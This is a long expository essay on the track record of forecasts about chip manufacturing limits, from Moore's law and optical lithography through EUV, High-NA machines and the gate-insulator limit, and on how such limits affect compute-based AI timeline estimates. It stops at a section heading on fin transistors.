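# The track record of hardware-limit forecasts and what it means for compute-based AI timelines

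## What a hardware-limit forecast says and why AI timelines depend on it

A limit forecast is a claim that some measure of computer hardware will stop improving, or improve much more slowly, at a stated value or date. Engineers have made such claims about chips since the 1970s, covering the smallest pattern that light can print on silicon, processor speed, memory density and the price of a factory. Limit forecasts matter for artificial intelligence because many predictions about its future rely on extrapolating computing power. If chips are about to stop getting better, the predicted dates are too early. How much too early depends on which measure stops improving and what else can grow in its place.

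### Chips, transistors and nodes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wires joining them. Manufacturers form the patterns for these parts by lithography, which means projecting light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. They later cut the wafer into chips. The first silicon integrated circuit, which Fairchild Semiconductor announced in 1961, had four transistors. By 2015 a logic chip could economically hold more than 10 billion, according to lithography specialist Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum.

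The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing a node and names it with a length, such as 5 nm or 3 nm (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter). These names no longer match the length they originally described. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) traces the definition to 1994, when a node was the half-pitch of the tightest layer on the chip, or half the distance between its repeated lines. By that definition, the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nm, while the industry was talking of 3 nm and 2 nm. Slides by Samavedam, of the Belgian research center imec, give a spacing of 20 to 22 nm for the wires at the "2 nm" node and 42 to 45 nm for the transistor gates. A nanometer is only about five silicon atoms wide, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, so anyone who reads the labels as lengths will think chips are closer to the atomic limit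 than they are.

### Moore's law and its revision

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then Fairchild's research director, explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper because they share the cost of the silicon and the package. Past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was 50 in 1965. He observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

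Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its sources to see how long it could last. Annual doubling from the single transistor of 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase by 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which multiply to 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. But in the newest memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, the components already sat side by side, with hardly any wasted space left to remove. Moore estimated that cleverness could add one more factor of four and concluded that by the end of the decade the doubling would take two years.

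"Moore's law" now usually refers to this two-year version. It is a limit forecast because Moore named a source of progress, estimated how much of it was left, and inferred what would follow. Mollick (2006) contrasts businesses' reverence for the law with its actual performance, including this revision after only a decade.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not the speed of computers. By Moore's account in The Chip Letter, the popular version, in which performance doubles every 18 months, came from his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined the two-year doubling with the fact that transistors were also getting faster. Transistors got faster under Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster at constant power per unit of area, which held until about the mid-2000s. Price-performance, a separate measure, is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted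 dollar buys. It depends on chip design and market prices as well as on transistors.

When people don't say which quantity they are forecasting, they can seem to disagree even if they don't. In September 2022, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel said it was alive and well. Both could have been right if one meant the cost of a transistor and the other meant the number of transistors on a chip.

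### The industry's own forecasts

Chipmakers have recorded their expectations in roadmaps since the early 1990s. The first was a US roadmap, followed by the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced between 1998 and 2015. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), run by the engineering society IEEE, replaced it in 2016. Both international roadmaps look 15 years ahead, according to IEEE's *What is the IRDS?*. A limit forecast had prompted the international effort. By the mid-1990s engineers could see that the insulating layer inside the transistor would shrink to 0.3 nm, a single layer of material, by 2005, according to AAAS's *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*.

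These documents are useful for checking forecasts because they give numbers and years for dozens of separate quantities and mark how confident the engineers were. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003), to which 936 experts contributed, color-codes the values in its tables. White means that manufacturers know how to reach the value and are refining the method, yellow means only that they know how, and red means that nobody knows a way to manufacture it. The industry called the red region the "Red Brick Wall".

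A red cell is weaker evidence of a coming halt than it looks. An earlier edition of the ITRS placed most of its red areas within five years, so the industry normally faced apparent limits only a few years away. The 2003 edition also warns readers against treating red numbers as targets, and divides them into two groups. Some are values the experts expected the industry to reach eventually, perhaps late, by a method not yet found. The others are values they expected it never to reach, either because a work-around would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. The table uses red for both of these last two outcomes, even though they mean opposite things for a buyer.

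The roadmaps and Moore's law also influenced the progress they predicted. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's projection a self-fulfilling prophecy because managers used it to set their goals. A warning about a limit can instead prompt the research that proves it wrong.

### How a computing forecast becomes an AI date

A compute-based AI timeline combines an estimate of how much training compute a capability will need with a projection of when a developer will be able to afford that much. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. The best-known compute-based timeline is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate the compute requirement, and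 forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when developers could meet it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress.

The affordable amount follows from an identity:

training compute = spending on hardware time × operations per dollar

Operations per dollar is price-performance multiplied by the time for which the buyer can use the machine, after allowing for electricity and idle hours. A limit on chips acts on operations per dollar and leaves spending alone. So if spending grows by a factor *s* each year, operations per dollar by a factor *p*, and the capability needs *G* times today's training compute, the wait in years is

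T = ln G / (ln s + ln p)

and a complete halt in hardware progress sets *p* to 1, which removes only the ln *p* term.

Suppose, for illustration, that spending on compute grows 2.5-fold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold. A capability that needs 100 times today's compute is then 3.7 years away. If chips stop improving tomorrow, it is 5.0 years away, a delay smaller than the uncertainty in most timeline forecasts. Now suppose the capability needs a million times today's compute and spending can never exceed 100 times today's level. Spending reaches that limit after five years, and hardware has to supply the remaining factor of 10,000, which takes until year 27. If hardware progress stops early, more compute will never deliver the capability. A chip limit therefore matters much more to someone who expects the capability in the 2050s than to someone who expects it soon.

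Recent growth has followed a similar pattern. For the largest training runs since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for a little over a quarter of the combined growth. If chips had stayed at their 2018 speed while the other two factors grew as they did, the product of the three would have grown about 2.6-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. This comparison is rough because faster chips may cost more, and a developer limited to slower ones might have bought a different number. Some of the gain in speed also came from designing chips for particular tasks, not only from smaller transistors.

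Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters therefore often work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms. Chip limits don't constrain algorithmic progress, but misjudging it can make the forecast date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, and that the large error was in algorithmic progress.

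### Limits of physics, of a method and of cost

Forecasters have used the word "limit" for claims of very different strength. A physical limit applies to every device in a broad class. For example, erasing one bit of information at a given temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, however engineers build the memory. In 1975 Moore named two other physical considerations, the charge on the electron and the atomic structure of matter, and judged that chips were still far from both. Chips that year had lines 5 micrometers wide, and he expected no basic problem at least until the lines reached one micrometer.

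A limit on one way of building hardware applies only as long as designers build it that way. The machines that print chips can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, so no single chip can be larger than 858 square millimeters. Designers who need more silicon than that divide the circuit among several chips and join them in one package. Gargini estimates that this takes 5 to 10% more silicon, because each chip needs its own connections around the edge, but a defect then ruins one small chip instead of a large one. A forecaster can therefore infer very little from the maximum chip size about how much computing a package can hold.

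A cost limit is reached when further improvement is possible but nobody will pay for it. The last ITRS predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economical by 2021, though manufacturers could probably keep raising density by stacking transistors in layers (*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, Physics Today, 2016). Moore came to worry about cost more than twenty years after founding Intel. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he wrote that a piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. Sales could not keep pace forever, because chips made up about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and, on the trend at the time, would have made up all of it by the middle of the 21st century.

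The timing of cost limits is the hardest to predict because it depends on how much customers will pay. A factory that would be unprofitable serving the phone market may be profitable if AI developers will pay enough for its chips. The two terms of the compute identity are then no longer independent, because heavy spending on AI can finance hardware improvements that would otherwise be too expensive.

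### Two verdicts for each forecast

One measure of hardware progress can stop growing while others continue, so a fair score must judge two things separately instead of marking the whole forecast right or wrong. The first is whether the quantity the forecaster named stopped or slowed at the predicted value and date. The second is whether the consequence the forecaster drew from that limit, such as slower computers or the end of Moore's law, came about.

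Some forecasts cannot get both verdicts. A forecast that gives no quantity or date cannot be judged on the quantity, and others cannot be judged yet. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that imec, in its 2026 roadmap, expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2030 and further scaling to require new technologies such as a stacked transistor design. If the quantity kept improving past the predicted limit, the forecast counts as wrong, even if it prompted the research that made the improvement possible. Such a forecast may have been very useful, but someone asking whether a limit is near wants to know whether predicted limits arrive.

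Hardware forecasts that are too optimistic matter as much as those that are too pessimistic. An engineer who sets a date for a faster chip that never appears misleads an AI forecaster as badly as one who predicts a limit that turns out not to exist.

Moore assessed his 1975 revision himself twenty years later. He had correctly predicted that the gains from cleverness would run out, but he was too optimistic about when growth would slow and slightly too pessimistic about the new rate. He had allowed annual doubling to continue for about another five years because he knew that Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way. Those memories never reached the market because alpha particles from the packaging material knocked out stored bits, and charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to them. The slowdown therefore began at once. Moore found that chips had stayed close to the growth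 from larger area and finer lines alone, which was 640-fold in sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months.

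## Predicted limits of optical lithography, 1977 to 2026

Most forecasts that light would soon be too coarse to print chip patterns are based on one short formula, so a reader can redo the arithmetic and see which number was wrong.

### How light prints a pattern

In lithography, a manufacturer first coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Lenses or mirrors then focus the image of the mask onto the resist. The manufacturer washes away the exposed resist and uses what remains as a stencil for adding or removing material, then repeats these steps for every layer of the chip.

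Light spreads as it passes through narrow openings, which blurs fine patterns. The Rayleigh formula estimates the smallest feature a machine can print:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is a length, the half-pitch for repeated lines, so smaller is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to a focus. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the print, including the resist, the mask and the manufacturer's control of the process. Engineers can print finer patterns by shortening the wavelength, increasing the numerical aperture or lowering k1.

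Enlarging the aperture has a drawback. The image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the wafer's surface, called the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

where k2 is about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the smallest feature but leaves only a quarter of the depth of focus. Wafers are never perfectly flat, so if the depth is too small, parts of the pattern blur.

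### The 1.44 micron limit

Rebecca Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how experts of the late 1970s calculated the end of optical lithography. The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nm. The experts took k1 to be about 1 and thought that the numerical aperture could not exceed about 0.167, which gives

1 × 436 nm / 0.167 = 2,611 nm, or 2.6 microns

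(a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter). They doubted that light sources would get much below 240 nm, so the final limit was

1 × 240 nm / 0.167 = 1,437 nm, or 1.44 microns.

Henderson calls the 240 nm source the "i-line", but that name refers to the 365 nm light of a mercury lamp. The 1.44 micron limit in her paper follows from 240 nm, whereas 365 nm would have given 2.2 microns. The experts expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over from optical lithography before the end of the 1980s.

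They had a reason for the figure of 0.167. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times as large as the resolution. Dividing one formula by the other gives

depth of focus / resolution = k2 / (k1 × numerical aperture)

and the wavelength cancels. With k2 at 0.5 and k1 at 1, a ratio of 3 allows an aperture of at most 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The leading machines, which scanned the pattern across the wafer using curved mirrors, were also very hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Two separate arguments gave the same ceiling, which probably made it look more solid than it was.

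Steppers, which use glass lenses rather than mirrors and print a small area of the wafer at a time, allowed larger apertures. Henderson dates their introduction to 1978. But *Marching of the microlithography horses*, a 2007 history by the TSMC lithographer Burn Lin, lists a Canon stepper with an aperture of 0.31 in 1975, so a machine that exceeded the ceiling may have existed before the forecasts Henderson examines. Nikon and Canon then repeatedly improved their lens designs, and apertures reached about 0.43 during the 1980s.

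By the early 1990s, leading chipmakers had also learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, about equal to the resolution. That raises the maximum aperture from 0.167 to 0.50 and, with 240 nm light, lowers the resolution limit from 1.44 to 0.48 microns. Better resists and tighter process control brought k1 down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 under more controlled conditions. Because these improvements multiply, an aperture 2.6 times as large and a k1 half as large shrink the smallest feature to about one-fifth of its size with the same light.

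The forecast was wrong on both counts. By 1987, according to Lin, most chip production used steppers that resolved a half-pitch of 0.75 microns, about half the supposed limit, and no rival had replaced them. The experts had taken the limit of mirror scanners, the machines they knew best, and applied it to all printing with light. Their calculation was roughly right for those scanners, which Lin estimates could do no better than 1.1 microns, even with 254 nm light and a k1 of 0.8.

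Henderson explains these failures well and draws on detailed evidence. She collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she interviewed more than a hundred people, including senior design engineers where possible, and then circulated written histories for them to correct. But her study can't be used to estimate how often calculated limits fail. In the appendix she explains how she compiled the product histories, but not how she chose the predictions that she plots against actual performance. Trade magazines may also have printed more predictions that optical lithography would end than predictions that it would continue.

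### Later limits, including those set by optimists

In 1975, Donald Herriott wrote that diffraction generally restricted optical production to lines wider than 5 microns. Lin thinks Herriott had in mind proximity printing, in which the mask sits just above the wafer with no lens between them. Proximity printing later reached 2 microns. In *The Development of Device Lithography*, Herriott (1983) described optical systems as the only candidates for volume production and reported that machines for 1 micron features had been developed.

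Kirk (1987), in *Optical Microlithography*, recalled a 1983 guest editorial that warned of "serious limitations" in optical lithography. The editorial introduced a journal issue on submicron printing that had papers on electron beams, X-rays and ion beams, but none on optical machines. By the time Kirk wrote, engineers had demonstrated half-micron printing with light.

Lin's own forecasts are a harder test because he was trying to be bold. In 1987, when factories were at 0.75 microns, he wrote that a resolution of 0.18 microns was "not impossible". He later judged that too pessimistic. He had not foreseen chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds the wafer flat between layers. Polishing cut the depth of focus that chipmakers needed from 650 nm to less than 200 nm. By the depth-of-focus formula, that change alone allows an aperture 1.8 times as large.

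Lin's next limit was 130 nm, based on 193 nm light, an aperture of 0.65 and a k1 of 0.44. He again required too much depth of focus and underestimated the lenses, which reached an aperture of 0.93. In 2004 he put the limit at 45 nm, and by 2007 at 19 nm. Over twenty years, one of the best-informed people in the field lowered his estimate of the limit by a factor of more than nine. He understood the formula but could not predict how far other engineers would improve the values that go into it.

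Henderson reported, without endorsing it, that experts in 1994 put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.20 microns, which at the rate of progress then meant it would be replaced in leading-edge production within three to four years. That forecast also failed. In the early 2000s, optical machines routinely printed lines less than 0.2 microns wide, according to a trade article by Hogan. Companies were making the latest microprocessors with 248 nm lasers, and a manager at the glassmaker Corning told Hogan that five or six years earlier nobody had thought this possible for that generation of chips.

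The US industry roadmap had a similar boundary. MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* reported that the roadmap called for 130 nm features by 2003 and was mostly marked red after that, because there was no agreed way to make features smaller than 100 nm. Lin wrote that by 2007 the industry was using light to manufacture circuits with 45 nm features.

Some forecasters of the period did better by predicting a feature size that optical lithography could reach instead of one at which it would stop. In 1987, Rothschild and Ehrlich wrote in *A review of excimer laser projection lithography* that ultraviolet gas lasers could take production toward 0.25 microns and might be used for most advanced manufacturing over the following decade. These lasers became the industry's standard light source, and manufacturers eventually used them to make features well below 0.25 microns.

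### The money spent on successors

Companies acted on these forecasts. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, according to Henderson. About a hundred million of that went on a facility with its own electron storage ring to produce the X-rays, according to a 1991 American Institute of Physics report. Smaller firms joined in. ATP's *Large-Scale Diode-Array Laser Technology for X-Ray Lithography* reviews a US government-funded project that ended in bankruptcy. Its backers had expected to sell into a worldwide market of more than $1.5 billion by 1994.

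Short wavelengths can print very fine lines, as the advocates of X-rays said, but there was no practical lens for X-rays of about 1 nm. The mask therefore had to be the same size as the finished pattern and sit within a few microns of the wafer. An optical stepper, by contrast, shrinks its mask's image four or five times, which shrinks the mask's errors too. The required feature size also kept shrinking. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 the machines had to approach 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

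In a paper carried by Semiconductor Digest, IBM's team still called X-rays the best option for future manufacturing after five years of running the facility. According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT later gave up after concluding that they could not solve the problems with the masks. Canon stopped its own X-ray work in 2001.

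Electron beams had even finer resolution. Pease notes in *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (2005) that researchers used them to draw lines under 100 nm wide in 1960 and a 10 nm feature in 1963. But an electron beam draws a pattern spot by spot, while light exposes a whole area at once, and a factory needs to expose many wafers an hour. Pease concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a Bell Labs paper, attributes the persistence of optical lithography to cost, since improving optical machines a little further had always been cheaper than replacing them.

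The planned successor to 193 nm lithography failed even though it was a conservative step. It would have used a 157 nm laser and kept transparent lenses. Sematech, an American chipmakers' consortium, expected it to be the state of the art by the end of 2005, according to Hogan, but Intel dropped it from its plans in May 2003. Lin (2003), in *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel*, cites estimates that the makers of the printing machines had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. InternetNews' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* put the industry's total investment in the billions.

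### Immersion and multiple patterning

Immersion lithography replaced 157 nm light. It fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with a thin layer of water, so the lens can focus a wider cone of light onto the resist. This raised the highest numerical aperture from 0.93 to 1.35, which makes the smallest feature 31% finer. Moving from 193 to 157 nm with the same aperture would have gained only 19% and required new lens materials, masks and resists. In 2004, IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* reported that 193 nm immersion had beaten the other contenders.

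With immersion, optical lithography at last approached a firm limit. When light passes through a mask of fine regular lines it splits into several beams, and the lens must collect at least two of them to reproduce the lines. Below a k1 of 0.25 it can collect only one, and the pattern disappears. For 193 nm light in water, the smallest half-pitch in one exposure is therefore

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm.

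In 2008, *FAB Expectations*, published by the optics society SPIE, put the practical limit at about 37 nm. The forecast held, since VerWey's table of light sources gives 38 nm as the smallest feature size for 193 nm lasers. It did better than its predecessors because the minimum factor of 0.25 in the resolution formula is set by the way waves form an image, not by the current skill of lens makers or factory staff.

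The same arithmetic applies to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that eventually followed:

| Light source | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch in one exposure (k1 = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, in air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Laser, in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm |

Optical lithography reached the predicted limit of 36 nm, but chips kept shrinking because the limit restricts only how closely lines can sit within a single exposure. The electrical engineer Eli Yablonovitch had told Hogan years earlier that the Rayleigh formula limits the density of lines, not the width of any one of them. A researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had printed an isolated line 9 nm wide with 248 nm light. Manufacturers print denser patterns by multiple patterning, in which they divide a pattern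 between two or more masks, each coarse enough to print, and combine the results on the wafer.

Manufacturers needed more time and money to achieve the extra density. Lin estimated in 2007 that double patterning nearly doubles the cost of lithography. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, estimates that nine EUV steps on a "7 nm" chip replace 34 steps with the older light, according to VerWey. The limit on line spacing had become economic, and it depended on how much the alternative would cost and when it would be ready.

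### EUV arrived about a decade late

EUV light has such a short wavelength that air and glass absorb it. An EUV machine makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, then guides it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light. Lin counted at least nine reflections between the source and the wafer, which would leave about 4% of the light. Other losses reduced this to about a thousandth of the original amount. Developers knew how fine a pattern EUV could print, but not when they could make the light bright enough to expose wafers at a profitable rate.

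Backers of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography set target dates that were years too early. ASML shipped the first machine it sold as a production system in 2013. An American consortium led by Intel, formed in 1997, had aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. Sematech aimed for first use in 2007, though its lithography director told Hogan that this could slip to 2008 or 2009. Intel said in 2004 that it was making progress toward using EUV in manufacturing in 2009. The industry roadmap of 2003 was more cautious and gave 2013, according to InternetNews' *Intel Puts Chipmaking Technique on the Fast Track*.

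Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019, ten years after Intel's predicted date and six years after the roadmap's. Intel did not start using EUV in production until 2023. The roadmap's smaller error may be luck, but Intel had a reason to name an early date because it wanted suppliers to invest in the technology.

Skeptics underestimated extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. When researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed an early version to the US government in 1986, reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 microns. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to optical lithography, behind X-rays, electron projection and ion projection, none of which succeeded. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

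In the same year, Pease saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography in mainstream production within a decade. He was right about EUV, which took four years longer than that. But he also called it irrational to keep working on EUV, which is now used to make all of the most advanced AI chips.

The forecasting errors about 193 nm lithography and EUV were connected. EUV's planners assumed that 193 nm light would reach its limit in the mid-2000s and scheduled EUV to replace it then. Immersion and multiple patterning kept 193 nm machines useful, so chipmakers could wait, and VerWey reports that this success made EUV less urgent. A forecaster in 2000 who expected optical lithography to fail in 2005 and EUV to take over at once would have been wrong about both technologies but much less wrong about chip density. Someone who expected only one of those two changes would have made a worse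 forecast of density.

### High-NA EUV and the price of the next step

ASML's newest machines, known as High-NA, print finer patterns by raising the numerical aperture of EUV from 0.33 to 0.55. Chipmakers already have a use for them, because the 20 to 22 nm wire spacing of the "2 nm" node is a half-pitch of 10 to 11 nm, at or just above the limit of an ordinary EUV machine in one exposure. Manufacturers can either use the new machine or make multiple exposures on the old one, much as they did with 193 nm light.

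The new High-NA machine costs around $400 million, twice as much as a standard EUV machine (Cherney, *Intel turns next generation ASML tool help make its laptop chips*). Its optics also halve the area it can print at once, from 858 to 429 square millimeters, so manufacturers have to join two exposures to make a larger chip. As of April 2026, TSMC had still not committed to using High-NA at any point through 2029 (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U*). A TSMC executive called the machine "very, very expensive" and said the company kept finding ways to make denser chips without it.

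In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA EUV machines to print some layers of some of its laptop processors (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*, High-NA had been expected to debut on a later Intel process toward the end of the decade. But Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines, so these chips don't depend on High-NA. By September, Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, including wafers for testing and research, according to ASML (2026).

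TSMC (2026) announced that month that it intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030. It is also working with ASML on larger masks to remove the need to join exposures, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and production by 2033. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* reports that Samsung also plans to use High-NA for its nodes from 2030.

Whether High-NA counts as early or late depends on which event a forecaster meant. Intel and ASML finished installing the first commercial machine in 2024, Intel shipped products in 2026, and TSMC plans to follow in 2030. A forecaster who expected AI chips to benefit soon after the 2024 installation would be about six years too early if TSMC keeps to its plan. EUV's history is a reason to expect further delay, especially for the larger masks, which need new equipment from many suppliers. But High-NA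 should be delayed less than EUV was, because the light source and resists already work in factories and TSMC is waiting mainly for the machine to become worth its price.

### Did optical lithography survive?

SPIE reported a joke among lithographers that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. Whether it has now died depends on whether EUV counts as optical. Researchers originally called EUV "soft X-ray projection lithography". They adopted the name "extreme ultraviolet" in 1993, partly to distance it from X-ray lithography, which had not worked, and link it to the deep ultraviolet light that factories were using successfully. Pease still called it a form of X-ray lithography in 2005. EUV machines have to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and Sematech's lithography director told Hogan that the change was "more of a revolution".

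There is still a good case for calling EUV lithography optical. An EUV machine projects a reduced image of a mask onto resist, and the Rayleigh formula gives its resolution, as it does for a stepper. Its mask is several times larger than the printed pattern, an advantage the X-ray machines of the 1980s lacked. If optical lithography is defined by how it forms an image, it survived, but if it is defined by transparent lenses, EUV replaced it for the finest layers in 2019.

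Some forecasts score differently depending on whether EUV counts as optical lithography. If it does, every prediction that X-rays or electron beams would take over mainstream production has failed so far. If EUV is instead an X-ray method, a trade magazine that called X-ray lithography the successor to optical in 1982 was right, though it was 37 years early and had a different kind of machine in mind. The limit of 1.44 microns was wrong either way, because ordinary ultraviolet light, with transparent lenses and a single exposure, got to within a few nanometers of 36 nm, about forty times finer than the experts of the late 1970s had thought possible.

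## Predicted minimum transistor sizes and end dates

Printing finer patterns helps only if transistors that small still work as switches. Since 1971, engineers have calculated the size at which transistors would stop working, and at least one of the limits they predicted was almost exactly right.

### Why a transistor cannot shrink forever

In a logic chip's transistor, a strip of silicon called the channel connects two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the channel with a thin insulator between them. The voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lets current through the channel or blocks it.

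As the channel gets shorter, the insulator has to get thinner, or the gate's field becomes too weak to control the current. But electrons behave partly as waves, and when the insulator is only a few atoms thick, the wave extends to the far side. Some electrons then get through without the energy normally needed to cross. This process, called tunneling, leaks current, which wastes power and heats the chip.

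A short channel also brings the drain close to the source. The drain's field then pulls current through the channel even when the gate is off. In the extreme case, called punch-through, the gate has no control over the current.

Random variation is a third problem. Manufacturers have traditionally set the voltage at which a transistor switches by adding impurity atoms to the channel. The atoms land at random, so the number in a channel meant to hold *N* is typically off by about the square root of *N*. That is an error of 1% for 10,000 atoms but 10% for 100, which is enough to make neighboring transistors switch at noticeably different voltages.

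In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares a bit to a pile of sand that engineers can keep halving until one grain is left. Digital circuits could shrink for so long because they only need to tell a pile from no pile. But shrinking has to stop before one grain is left, because a chip with billions of transistors fails once the piles vary too much in size.

### The first calculations

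Hoeneisen and Mead (1971), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, calculated the smallest workable transistor from two effects, punch-through and the electrical breakdown of the gate insulator. They considered variation in impurities a less severe limit. Their smallest transistor had a channel one-tenth as long as the shortest at the time, and a chip could hold 10 million to 100 million of them per square centimeter.

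That was an optimistic forecast in 1971, since a tenfold reduction in length means about a hundred times as many transistors in the same area, but it still underestimated the density that chips would reach. Some logic chips in 2015 held more than 10 billion transistors. They could be no larger than the area a lithography machine exposes, 8.58 square centimeters, so they had at least 1.2 billion transistors per square centimeter. The forecast was too low partly because breakdown and punch-through both depend on voltage, and later chips ran at much lower voltages than those of 1971.

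The electrical engineer James Meindl later wrote in a National Academies publication that the theoretical minimum size "may never become practical" because of the limits of lithography. Lithography eventually improved so much that the transistor's own physics became the tighter constraint.

### The gate insulator reached its limit

By 1998, chipmakers had made the gate insulator from silicon dioxide for more than 30 years. That year *MOS Scaling*, a paper by the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr, calculated how thin the insulator could get. It set the limit at the thickness where as much current tunneled through the insulator as already leaked from source to drain when the transistor was off. For a chip running at 1 volt, that thickness was about 1.6 nm.

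The insulator's minimum thickness of 1.6 nm implied a minimum channel length, because the channel in Intel's processes had stayed about 45 times as long as the insulator was thick over the previous two decades. That ratio gives a minimum of 72 nm, but the engineers worked from their plotted data and put the limits at 60 nm for the channel and 100 nm for the gate above it. They concluded that conventional transistors would reach these limits in 2002, with the 0.13 micron process.

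In 1999 researchers at Bell Laboratories looked for a limit that did not depend on how much leakage a designer would accept. Using an electron microscope, they found that electron states from the silicon extend a short way into the oxide on each side. If the two regions overlap, the oxide stops insulating. They put the fundamental minimum thickness at 0.7 nm, about four silicon atoms, and at 1.2 nm after allowing for the roughness of real surfaces. In their samples, a 1.8 nm layer leaked about a millionth as much current as a 1 nm layer.

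Packan repeated Intel's warning in *Science* the same year. The Register's *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs* (1999) reported that future transistors would consist of fewer than 100 atoms. This must refer to the impurity atoms, because a cube of silicon 20 nm on each side contains about 400,000 atoms. The Register also noted that earlier predictions of a standstill had proved false.

The insulator stopped shrinking at 1.2 nm. Intel reached that thickness in 2003 with its 90 nm generation and could go no thinner for the 65 nm generation, according to *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007). The Bell Laboratories figure for practical oxides was therefore correct. Intel's figure of 1.6 nm was too high because it was based on a judgment about acceptable leakage, and chipmakers accepted much more. Leakage through the gate rose about 100-fold between 2001 and 2003 chips.

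The way out was a different material. The gate's control over the channel depends on a ratio:

gate control ∝ k / insulator thickness

where k measures how well the insulator concentrates an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. A material with a k of 20 could in principle be five times as thick, 6 nm instead of 1.2 nm, and control the channel equally well while letting far fewer electrons tunnel through.

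The 1998 paper had named these "high-k" insulators as the key to further shrinking, but finding one that worked took most of a decade. For two years every candidate Intel tested performed poorly, because charge became trapped in tiny gaps in the material. Intel solved that problem by depositing the insulator one layer of atoms at a time. The new transistors then needed too much voltage and switched too slowly, until Intel replaced the silicon gate with a metal one.

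In 1998 Thompson and colleagues considered metal gates incompatible with small transistors, because a single metal suited neither of the two types of transistor on a chip. Intel eventually used two metals. Its first processors with a high-k insulator went into production in late 2007, while the industry roadmap had called for a new insulator between 2002 and 2005. Mark Bohr co-wrote both the 1998 paper that described the limit and the 2007 account of how Intel got around it.

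The insulator forecasts therefore predicted the quantity well, but newspapers drew the wrong conclusion from them. Silicon dioxide reached its limit within about a year of Intel's date, but transistors kept shrinking, and by 2007 the smallest feature of Intel's transistors measured 35 nm.

### Fins and wrapped gates

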